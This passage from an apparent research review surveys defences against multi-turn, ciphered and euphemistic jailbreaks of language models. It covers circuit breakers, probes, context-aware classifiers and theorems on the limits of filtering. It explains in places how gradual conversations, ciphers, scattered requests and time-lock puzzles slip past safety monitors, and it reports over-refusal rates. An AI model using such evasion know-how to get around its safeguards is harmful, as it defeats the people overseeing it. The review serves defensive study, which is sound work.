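These percentages are rough. With 20 conversations per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not, so the researchers must have left some conversations out of the count. They also found that the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. The two rows of the table come from different goals and judges, so the change within each row is more informative than the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%.

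To find out why the defence failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote five successful attack conversations by hand and studied the representations of the final answers. They first trained probes to tell harmful single-turn answers from harmless ones, using 2,400 examples of each from the circuit-breaker training data. The probes classified each token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes) separately. They classified 99.7% of held-out tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers. The researchers seem to have divided the data by token rather than by answer, so parts of the same answer may have appeared in both training and testing, which would make the probes look more accurate than they are.

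They then kept each final answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. When the model received only the last question and answer, the probes usually marked many of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually reduced the share of tokens marked harmful sharply, and restoring more of the conversation tended to reduce it further. With the full conversation, the representations of most final answers were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content made the share rise again. Since the answer's text stayed the same, only the context can explain these changes.

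Two further experiments tested which part of the context was responsible. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the division into turns was not the cause. Preventing the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's questions probably mattered more.

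Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no message in such a conversation supplies explicitly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in a harmless region from one turn to the next. By the last turn, the model has enough context to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

Suppose a user asks the film site's chatbot about toys of the 1870s, then about the props in Kane's childhood scenes, and finally about what happened to one of them. The last answer gives away the ending, but after the earlier questions the model may represent it as film history rather than as a spoiler. A circuit breaker trained on spoilers would then not redirect that representation. The loss for harmless text could even help preserve the answer, because it trains the model to leave representations of ordinary film talk unchanged.

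The argument that wording doesn't matter relies on Zou and colleagues' assumption that harmful content has much the same representation however a user obtains it. If context can move that representation into a harmless region, the argument has a serious problem, because suppression that depends on a harmful representation will fail.

The evidence for this explanation is narrow. It comes from one method of attack on one family of 8-billion-parameter models, and the attack succeeded in all five conversations, leaving no failed ones for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes may have detected some other difference between the training examples and the conversations. A probe trained only on single questions and answers might give more "harmless" readings after any long conversation. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation before the same harmful answers would help to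 test this.

### Signs that the harm is still detectable

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, a broader study of three models and three ways of conducting gradual conversations. For each model, they computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average representation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. They then used AUROC to measure how well this direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones at different stages.

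Separation improved as the conversations went on and was best when the model had the full history. Directions calculated from the final turns worked better than those from single prompts. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that gradual attacks do not succeed by preventing the model from detecting harmfulness.

The two studies may be compatible, because Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer. A gradual conversation could also change the direction in which a model represents harm without removing the representation, so a probe would have to be fitted on conversations rather than single prompts to detect it. The best direction differed between the three attack methods, so training on one kind of conversation may give weaker protection against another.

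Husieva and Alvarez also mention a simpler explanation for part of the improvement, which is that later messages may be more openly harmful and so easier to classify. Their analysis is correlational and does not test a defence.

GradSafe, a different kind of detector, gave results closer to Bullwinkel's. It examines gradients, which indicate how a model's weights would change if it trained on a given text. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that GradSafe could tell harmful conversations written by people from ordinary chats, but could not tell successful Crescendo conversations from ordinary chats. In one setting its AUROC was 0.305, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually scored the ordinary chats as more dangerous. The Crescendo messages were polished and calm, whereas real chats can be emotional or touch on sensitive subjects.

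### Adding conversations to the training data

Circuit breakers may have failed on gradual conversations in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study because their training data contained none. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already retrained circuit breakers with harmful multi-turn dialogues in *X-Boundary*. They tested the retrained models on several kinds of gradual conversation, including Crescendo and ActorAttack, and measured how often the models refused harmless prompts from the PHTest collection.

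| Model and training | Crescendo succeeds | ActorAttack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 34.0% | 58.5% | 13.7% |
| With retrained circuit breakers | 10.0% | 16.5% | 52.0% |
| With X-Boundary | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 76.0% | 5.6% |
| With retrained circuit breakers | 12.0% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| With X-Boundary | 16.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |

The extra data worked, but the retrained Llama model refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so part of its resistance may have come from refusing sensitive subjects in general. The dialogues came from the same earlier research as ActorAttack, so the drop for Crescendo is better evidence that the protection extends to other kinds of conversation.

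Lu and colleagues found that the representations of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how a drug damages the body, were mixed in with harmful ones. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a third loss to separate them. This loss has the same form as the rerouting loss, but pushes the representations of refusals to harmful requests to right angles with those of borderline harmless exchanges. X-Boundary removed much of the over-refusal, although the Llama model still refused harmless prompts twice as often as before any training.

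X-Boundary also did well on *MultiBreak* (2026), a newer benchmark of multi-turn attacks. It reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%, though that means nearly one attack in five still succeeded.

Results differ greatly between studies, even for an unprotected model. Crescendo succeeded against Llama-3-8B 34% of the time in the X-Boundary tests and 64.2% of the time in Bullwinkel's. The choice of goals, attacking model and judge evidently has a large effect on the results.

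Developers can also combine circuit breakers with other defences. Automated attacks often use a judge model's scores to decide what to ask next. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the protected model's replies, without changing their meaning, so that these scores mislead the attacker. Combining this method with circuit breakers protected the model better than either defence alone.

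For models that reason in writing before they answer, developers can also use training to change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training reduced harmful answers under Crescendo from 52.5% to 15%. The trained model refused when the conversation began to turn towards harm, before the final request.

### Training against attacks that change

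A fixed set of examples, however broad, can go out of date as the model changes during training. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), short for "jailbreak path unlearning", presents a method that keeps looking for new examples. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities.

The researchers first studied a model that had undergone an earlier form of unlearning. Successful attacks mostly used parameters in the middle layers that the unlearning had not erased. In later layers, however, the attacks' effects converged with those of plainly worded harmful requests. An edited image generator can fail similarly when it still produces a concept from a description, even though it no longer does so from the concept's name.

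JPU repeats three steps:

1. It tries a collection of attack prompts on the current model, keeps those that the model does not reliably refuse, and makes variations of them.
2. It estimates which connections carry the harmful answer. The score for each is |*W*| × |*A* × ∇*A*|, where *W* is the weight, *A* the activation and ∇*A* the gradient, a measure of how much a small change in the activation would affect the start of a compliant answer. It subtracts the score for ordinary prompts and selects the connections with the highest results.
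3. It retrains those connections to produce refusals and to move the representation towards a safe reference point, while a further loss preserves ordinary abilities.

The main test used 70,000 prompts from six attack methods. The table also shows how often each model refused harmless prompts from a collection called XSTest.

| Training | Llama-2-7B, attacks succeed | Llama-2-7B, harmless refused | Llama-3-8B, attacks succeed | Llama-3-8B, harmless refused |
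|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 29.8% | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

JPU beat circuit breakers on both models and caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Its advantage was much smaller on Llama-3-8B, where about three-quarters of the originally successful attacks still worked. On Llama-2, Wang and colleagues also tried a version that trained on a fixed collection of attacks. It did worse than the full method even when the collection included every type of attack, which suggests a variety of attacks alone is not enough.

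JPU shows that using examples that change can help against disguised single prompts. But the attacks it lists include no gradual conversations, so it leaves open whether such examples would help against the conversations that defeated circuit breakers.

### Linking recognition to refusal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) addressed the gap between recognising harm and refusing it. Models represent harm and refusal in partly separate directions, so an attack can suppress one without the other. The researchers also found that models often represented an answer as harmful while writing it, even when they had represented the request as harmless, but by then it was usually too late to refuse.

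This evidence supports Zou and colleagues' decision to intervene on the answer, but it comes from single-prompt attacks rather than gradual conversations like Bullwinkel's.

HARC trains a model to activate both directions whenever a prompt is harmful. It minimises

max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is a minimum value. If *m* were 0.5 and an attack gave 0.6 for harmfulness but 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would strengthen the refusal. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. For harmless prompts, training pushes both similarities down to zero or below.

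The table compares HARC with retrained circuit breakers on three kinds of attack. The last row also includes a fourth.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit breakers | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewording | 47.0% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 51.5% | 14.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 48.3% | 4.0% |
| Disguise as computer code | 35.0% | 27.7% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
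| Average of four attacks | 43.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 50.9% | 13.3% |

Circuit breakers worked much better on Llama than on Qwen, so results from Llama models may not apply to other models. HARC did well on both, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. It has not been tested against attackers who know how it works, and someone with the weights could undo it by retraining on about 160 harmful examples.

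Both methods gave little protection against requests disguised as computer code, the closest thing in these tests to a coded request. The models represented these prompts much like harmless ones, and HARC can only strengthen a sign of harm that is already there. Chua and colleagues consider protecting a model that represents both the request and its own answer as harmless an open problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe models do this in gradual conversations.

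## Probes and context-aware classifiers against coded requests

Circuit breakers and HARC change a model's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and attach a detector that interrupts the model. A probe reads the activations the model already computes, so it can detect only what the model has represented. A context-aware classifier is usually a separate language model that judges each answer together with the request that led to it, and it has to work out any disguised meaning itself.

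### How a probe scores each token

The simplest probe is linear. For each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*.

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the score *z* into a probability. Suppose a token has only two activations, (2, 1), the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is −1. The score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

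Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

One suspicious word can give a harmless message a high score, so the system averages the scores of the 16 most recent tokens. It updates this average with each new token, so it can stop an answer partway through. The invented example below uses two messages to the film site and averages four tokens instead of 16.

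| Message | Token scores | Highest probability for one token | Average score | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mentions a sled | −3, −2, 4, −3 | 98% | −1 | 27% |
| Spoiler, doesn't mention a sled | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 88% | 1 | 73% |

A probe that used only the highest-scoring token would rate the harmless message as more suspicious than the spoiler. Averaging reverses the order.

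The training labels cover whole conversations, so if two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the positions that already score high. If the averaged scores at two positions are −2 and 2, their weights are about 2% and 98%. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty.

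They compared this probe with two language models fine-tuned as classifiers on the same kind of data, setting all three to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from hired testers, the probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. The two classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's, so the activations apparently contained information that the text classifiers did not capture.

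### Enciphered requests

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested whether a probe can detect a disguised subject. They trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect harmful requests about biology. They then enciphered the users' messages in five ways that replaced or rearranged the letters.

The original model could not read the ciphers, and four kinds of probe did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.67. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations in each cipher, with examples that explained the encoding. Without retraining, the same probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. The study's headline figure is 0.9885, compared with 0.999 for plain text.

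This is the strongest evidence so far that detection inside a model can work on disguised messages, because the messages and the probes were the same before and after the model learned to read the code. A detector that reacted to odd-looking text would not have improved, so the probes must have responded to something that the model recovered by decoding the messages.

The ciphers still made He and colleagues' own probe less accurate. It scored a harmful message below a harmless one 10 to 30 times as often as in plain text, though such errors remained rare. Training can also teach a model to evade detection by probes, but this experiment did not include such training.

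Smaller alterations can lower a probe's score even when the model still interprets the text correctly. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, altered the surface form of paired requests and asked a Qwen model which request in each pair was harmful. In 135 pairs, the model answered correctly before and after the change, and the harmful request had originally triggered the probe. One kind of alteration took 50 of those 135 harmful requests below the probe's threshold. However, the probe read only the first 64 tokens, and this alteration made every request longer than that, so the probe may have missed some requests because the relevant words came later.

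*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attacks in which customers use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher. One of the ciphers produces harmless-looking verse that human reviewers and ordinary filters can miss. Probes trained on several fine-tuned models detected more than 99% of harmful requests, including some in ciphers kept out of the training data. The probes caught more attacks, with fewer false positives, than a leading language model instructed to look for hidden messages.

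Youstra and colleagues also found at least 100 directions in the activations, all at right angles to one another, each of which was enough to detect harmfulness perfectly. An attacker is therefore unlikely to remove every trace of harmfulness by suppressing one direction, but a probe that uses only one direction could miss harm represented along another.

### Why a euphemism may be harder to detect than a cipher

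An enciphered message has a plain original that names its subject. A model that can decode the cipher can represent an enciphered "sled", for example, much as it would represent the plain word, and the probe's training covered plain text of this kind.

The model has to infer what "umbrella" or the description of Kane's toy refers to, because no fixed rule turns either into plain wording. It may do so without representing the answer as a spoiler, just as models apparently don't represent harmful answers as harmful in gradual conversations. Even the verse in Youstra and colleagues' test followed a fixed rule for extracting the message, so it was closer to a cipher than to a euphemism.

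He et al. showed that a probe can detect a harmful meaning after the model has recovered it from a cipher. Researchers have to test separately whether a model represents the harm in an indirect request.

### When inputs differ from the training data

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing indirect requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes for Google's Gemini models on short prompts and some conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on several kinds of input that the system might receive in use.

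Some tests hid an attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Others used conversations that began harmlessly and escalated. In another test, a language model rewrote each attack as a natural part of a story, and an automated check confirmed that the story still led to a harmful answer. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last column shows the share of harmless questions about computer security that it flagged.

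| Detector | Short, plain attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Escalating conversations | Attacks in stories | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, which weights tokens differently | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
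| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a request of 1,000 tokens scores 2 per token, and the 899,000 tokens of code around it score −1. The average is about −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Google's selected probe avoids this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average.

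Using the highest score also causes false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for something harmless to score high. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of attacks it missed in them to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

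The better design hardly helped with attacks written as stories. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, about five times its rate for plain attacks. The probe read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed only half as many stories when asked to judge the text itself. The model could therefore detect many of the attacks that the probe missed. Part of this difference may come from a more cautious threshold, since Flash also flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe did. Asking a model to look for attacks may also change what it represents internally.

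When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which describes a probe trained on much more data. The probe carries information forward from earlier tokens. Its training data contained more than a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. The labels marked individual requests and actions, so the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless refusal that followed it.

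In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, and the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the test. In one example, a user described destroying a company's billing records as routine clean-up. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, but Kimi K3 flagged neither.

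That example is closer to a euphemism than any cipher is, but one selected case cannot show how often the probe succeeds with such language. The probe also had an advantage in the comparison because it had been trained on a million examples of this kind, whereas Kimi K3 received only written instructions. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples would have tested more fairly whether reading activations helps.

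On isolated requests, text classifiers did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of harmful requests and flagged 0.27% of harmless ones.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against their company's model. Adding the probe would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack would still have worked for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures do not measure how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

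### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic's first classifiers checked requests and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The examples included attempts to establish a code between the user and the model, and the request classifier learned to block these attempts.

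The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than the later version. The researchers tested the later version mainly with automated attacks, and it refused more than 95% of them.

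Later testing found two weaknesses. Users could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, with the request as context. They tested this and later versions on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

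| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The combined check's lower failure rate is based on small counts. If the first two systems had the same true failure rate, the second would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time by chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

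Finding a universal jailbreak also took longer against the combined check. Testers found four against the separate checks, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the combined check, after 100 hours. The results do not separate coded attacks from other kinds, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from decoding disguised answers.

Flagged traffic fell from 0.38% with the original safeguard to 0.05%, but the table shows that the newer study's version of the separate checks already flagged only 0.073%. Most of the fall therefore probably came from other changes, such as where the researchers set the thresholds.

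In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a language-model classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the combined check on its own. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak.

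The paid testers had not found a universal jailbreak in the intermediate two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system's result came from the same kind of testing, so it is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find but weaker evidence that none exist.

### How disguise affects the answer

A model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer may also reason less well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain language. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer.

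Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. Someone who gets past the filter by disguising a request this way may therefore get a wrong answer, which matters most to people who lack the expertise to notice.

The difference between the two attacks is less reassuring, because it suggests that people could look for disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less. Neither attack used an answer that makes sense only when read with the request, so the figures may not apply to metaphors and substituted words. An indirect question in ordinary language might reduce accuracy very little, since the model doesn't have to decode or encode anything.

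Some ciphers are too difficult to be useful. Youstra and colleagues dropped two from their benchmark because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in them.

### Harmless requests on the same subject

A probe can catch a disguised request by recognising its topic, but it may then also block legitimate questions about that topic. He et al. wrote 448 clearly harmless prompts that used alarming biological terms in settings such as crosswords and translations. All their probes and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these prompts.

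Their own training method requires support from several parts of a conversation before a probe labels it harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe trained this way caught 36% more harmful exchanges than an earlier probe. But most of the probes they examined still flagged questions about a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

Schwarz studied the problem using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one person might analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while another might adapt it for an attack. Schwarz fitted probes on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The table shows results on a broad test and on 70 matched pairs.

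| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The last two columns refer to the matched pairs. At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test for excessive refusals. A developer who relied on that test would not have learned that the probes blocked most legitimate requests on sensitive topics.

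The probes still partly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, but scores also varied between topics. If the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 3 also blocks the harmless one that scored 4.

Other kinds of probe trained on the same data made the opposite error. They blocked no more than 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

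Schwarz also trained two simple classifiers on word and letter patterns. They reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A detector can therefore score very well on a broad test by recognising typical vocabulary. Similarly, if the harmless messages in the cipher experiment were mostly about other subjects, the probes could have scored well by recognising biology in the decoded text, without distinguishing harmful intent.

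Probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models that Schwarz tested this way, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Probes trained on the 70 pairs and tested on two other collections reached 0.930 to 0.982. The original probes failed at least partly because their training examples did not teach them to separate requests on the same topic.

However, text classifiers trained on the matched pairs also did well, reaching 0.908 to 0.955 on the main collection. Adding activations to the text features did not measurably improve the results. The wording of the pairs evidently still contained clues, so the recovery does not establish that the probes relied on a deeper understanding of intent.

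The blocking rates are not estimates for a commercial system, because language models wrote the pairs, Schwarz selected and labelled them, and all were single messages in English. The original probes also learned from only 200 examples, while companies can train on far more and include harmless expert questions. But even a much better detector cannot determine from a request alone whether its author has permission to investigate a program. Schwarz suggests checking verified evidence of the user's role and authorisation as well as the probe's score.

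## What theory says about the limits of filtering and erasure

An experiment can show that a particular filter failed, but a better one might have succeeded. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that certain filters must fail no matter how well developers build them. Their theorems rely on assumptions that real requests often only partly meet.

### Undecidable programs and reversible codes

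*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. The theorem is that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The film site cannot have a checker that always correctly determines whether a program would ever print the ending of *Citizen Kane*. With such a checker, someone could take any other program, suppress its output, and add an instruction to print the ending once the original program finishes. Checking the combined program would then show whether the original ever finishes, which no procedure can determine for every program.

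Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge everything they might write. But most coded requests have nothing to do with programs, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem behind this limit "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a filter could still recognise most harmful programs and refuse any it cannot analyse. Antivirus software is useful despite facing the same obstacle.

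Another of their arguments covers texts of limited length. A reversible code can change every letter of a text, but a reader who can undo the code can still recover the whole text. If a filter should block a text, it should therefore also block any coded version that the user can decode, but it has no information about which codes the user knows.

Suppose a model can give only four answers: a weather report, a recipe, a film quiz and the ending of *Kane*. If the user and the model share a code that swaps the ending with the weather report, the weather report reveals the ending. Other codes can make the recipe or the quiz reveal it, so a filter that must guard against every code has to block all four answers. The same reasoning applies to any number of possible answers, so a filter that checks only the output and must guard against every code has to either permit them all or block them all.

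The proof assumes the model can apply whatever code the user describes. *Position* (2024), the published version of the study, acknowledges that existing models may not be able to do this, although access to tools that run programs would help them. The Llama model in the cipher experiments, for example, needed extra training before it could read the messages.

The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that judges the request and answer together could notice that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such filters. A code that turns the ending into a sensible weather report has to be designed around both texts, and a user who already had the ending wouldn't need to ask for it. A general-purpose cipher avoids this problem but usually produces odd-looking text, which a filter can refuse, though doing so also blocks some legitimate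 uses.

The argument applies better to substituted words than to indirect descriptions. A filter that receives only "the boy loses his umbrella" cannot determine whether "umbrella" means the sled. But anyone who knows the film can work out what a description of Kane's toy refers to. A filter can include the same knowledge, so the theorem does not show that it must miss the reference.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider users who split a forbidden request into harmless parts and combine the answers. A filter that examines each conversation separately never receives the whole request. Even a model that could give only two different answers could reveal any text one binary digit at a time, but at eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. Asking for larger parts would take fewer questions, but the user would have to know which parts to request and how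 they fit together.

### Prompts that take too long to decipher

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a separate result for filters on prompts, which Glukhov's theorem about codes does not cover. Companies usually make a filter smaller and faster than the model it protects, to save money and avoid delays. A prompt could therefore hide something that the model has time to uncover but the filter does not.

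In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computation to open. Using many processors at once doesn't help.
2. Someone locks a forbidden request in such a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking prompt. Anyone without enough time to open the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.
3. The filter has to decide before it could open the puzzle.
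4. The model has enough time, so it opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

The filter must then treat harmless prompts and hidden requests alike. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it catches only about 1% of hidden requests, and its AUROC is about 0.5. To catch more of them, it must block more harmless prompts.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. Quantum computers could break the original 1996 design, though newer designs may resist them. The theorem also requires many possible harmless prompts, because otherwise a request could not be hidden among them.

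The proof applies only if the filter takes far fewer steps than the model. If opening the puzzle takes *t* steps, the proof typically covers filters that take about *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. For example, if ε = 0.5 and the puzzle takes a million steps, the filter is limited to about a thousand. The proof does not show how large the gap must be for a particular commercial filter and model.

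The biggest limitation of the proof is the model it uses. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt and obeys whatever it finds, and they accept that this behaviour may be contrived. They prove that such a model can exist, not that any commercial model works this way. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

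However, the existence of such a model may be enough to concern an outside auditor, who cannot rule out that a model behaves this way without inspecting it. No fast external filter is therefore guaranteed to work for every model. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that manage cryptocurrency, by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed theoretical.

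The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments. Two small filters missed 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in their original wording. Encoding the prompts raised the share missed in nine of ten tests. These tests measured only whether the filters missed the prompts, not whether a model could understand the encoded versions, which an attack also requires.

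If the model and the user share a secret key, the barrier applies to any efficient filter, even one slower than the model. Customers who fine-tune a model to use a private cipher come close to this situation. In tests by Youstra and colleagues, however, probes on such models' activations detected nearly all harmful requests. A method that defeats a text filter therefore does not necessarily defeat a detector that reads the model's activations after the model has decoded the message.

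Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The limit applies only when it is hard to determine whether an answer is harmful, as with their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A plain statement that Rosebud was the sled is easy to judge, so the theorem does not imply that a filter would miss it.

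Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses. Meeting both requirements may not be enough. A probe saves computation by reading what the model has already deciphered, but it can miss a request that the model represents in an unfamiliar form. In a follow-up study that Ball and colleagues describe, safeguards trained into commercial models failed to detect hidden commands, which the models then recovered and carried out. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor in a model, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* discusses.

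Other theorems concern the model's own behaviour. Glukhov and colleagues summarise *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) as showing that if a model has any chance of misbehaving, some prompt can make it misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews proofs that checking a model's behaviour on every possible input is computationally hard or even undecidable. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, so some restricted systems may still be easy to check.

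### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows how to edit a model's representations with a mathematical guarantee that linear predictors, such as the simplest probes, can no longer use them to identify a chosen concept.

The guarantee depends on averages. If representations of texts about sleds have the same mean as those of other texts, no linear predictor fitted with a convex loss can predict whether a text is about sleds better than a constant guess. A convex loss, such as squared error, is one where the average of several predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their separate losses.

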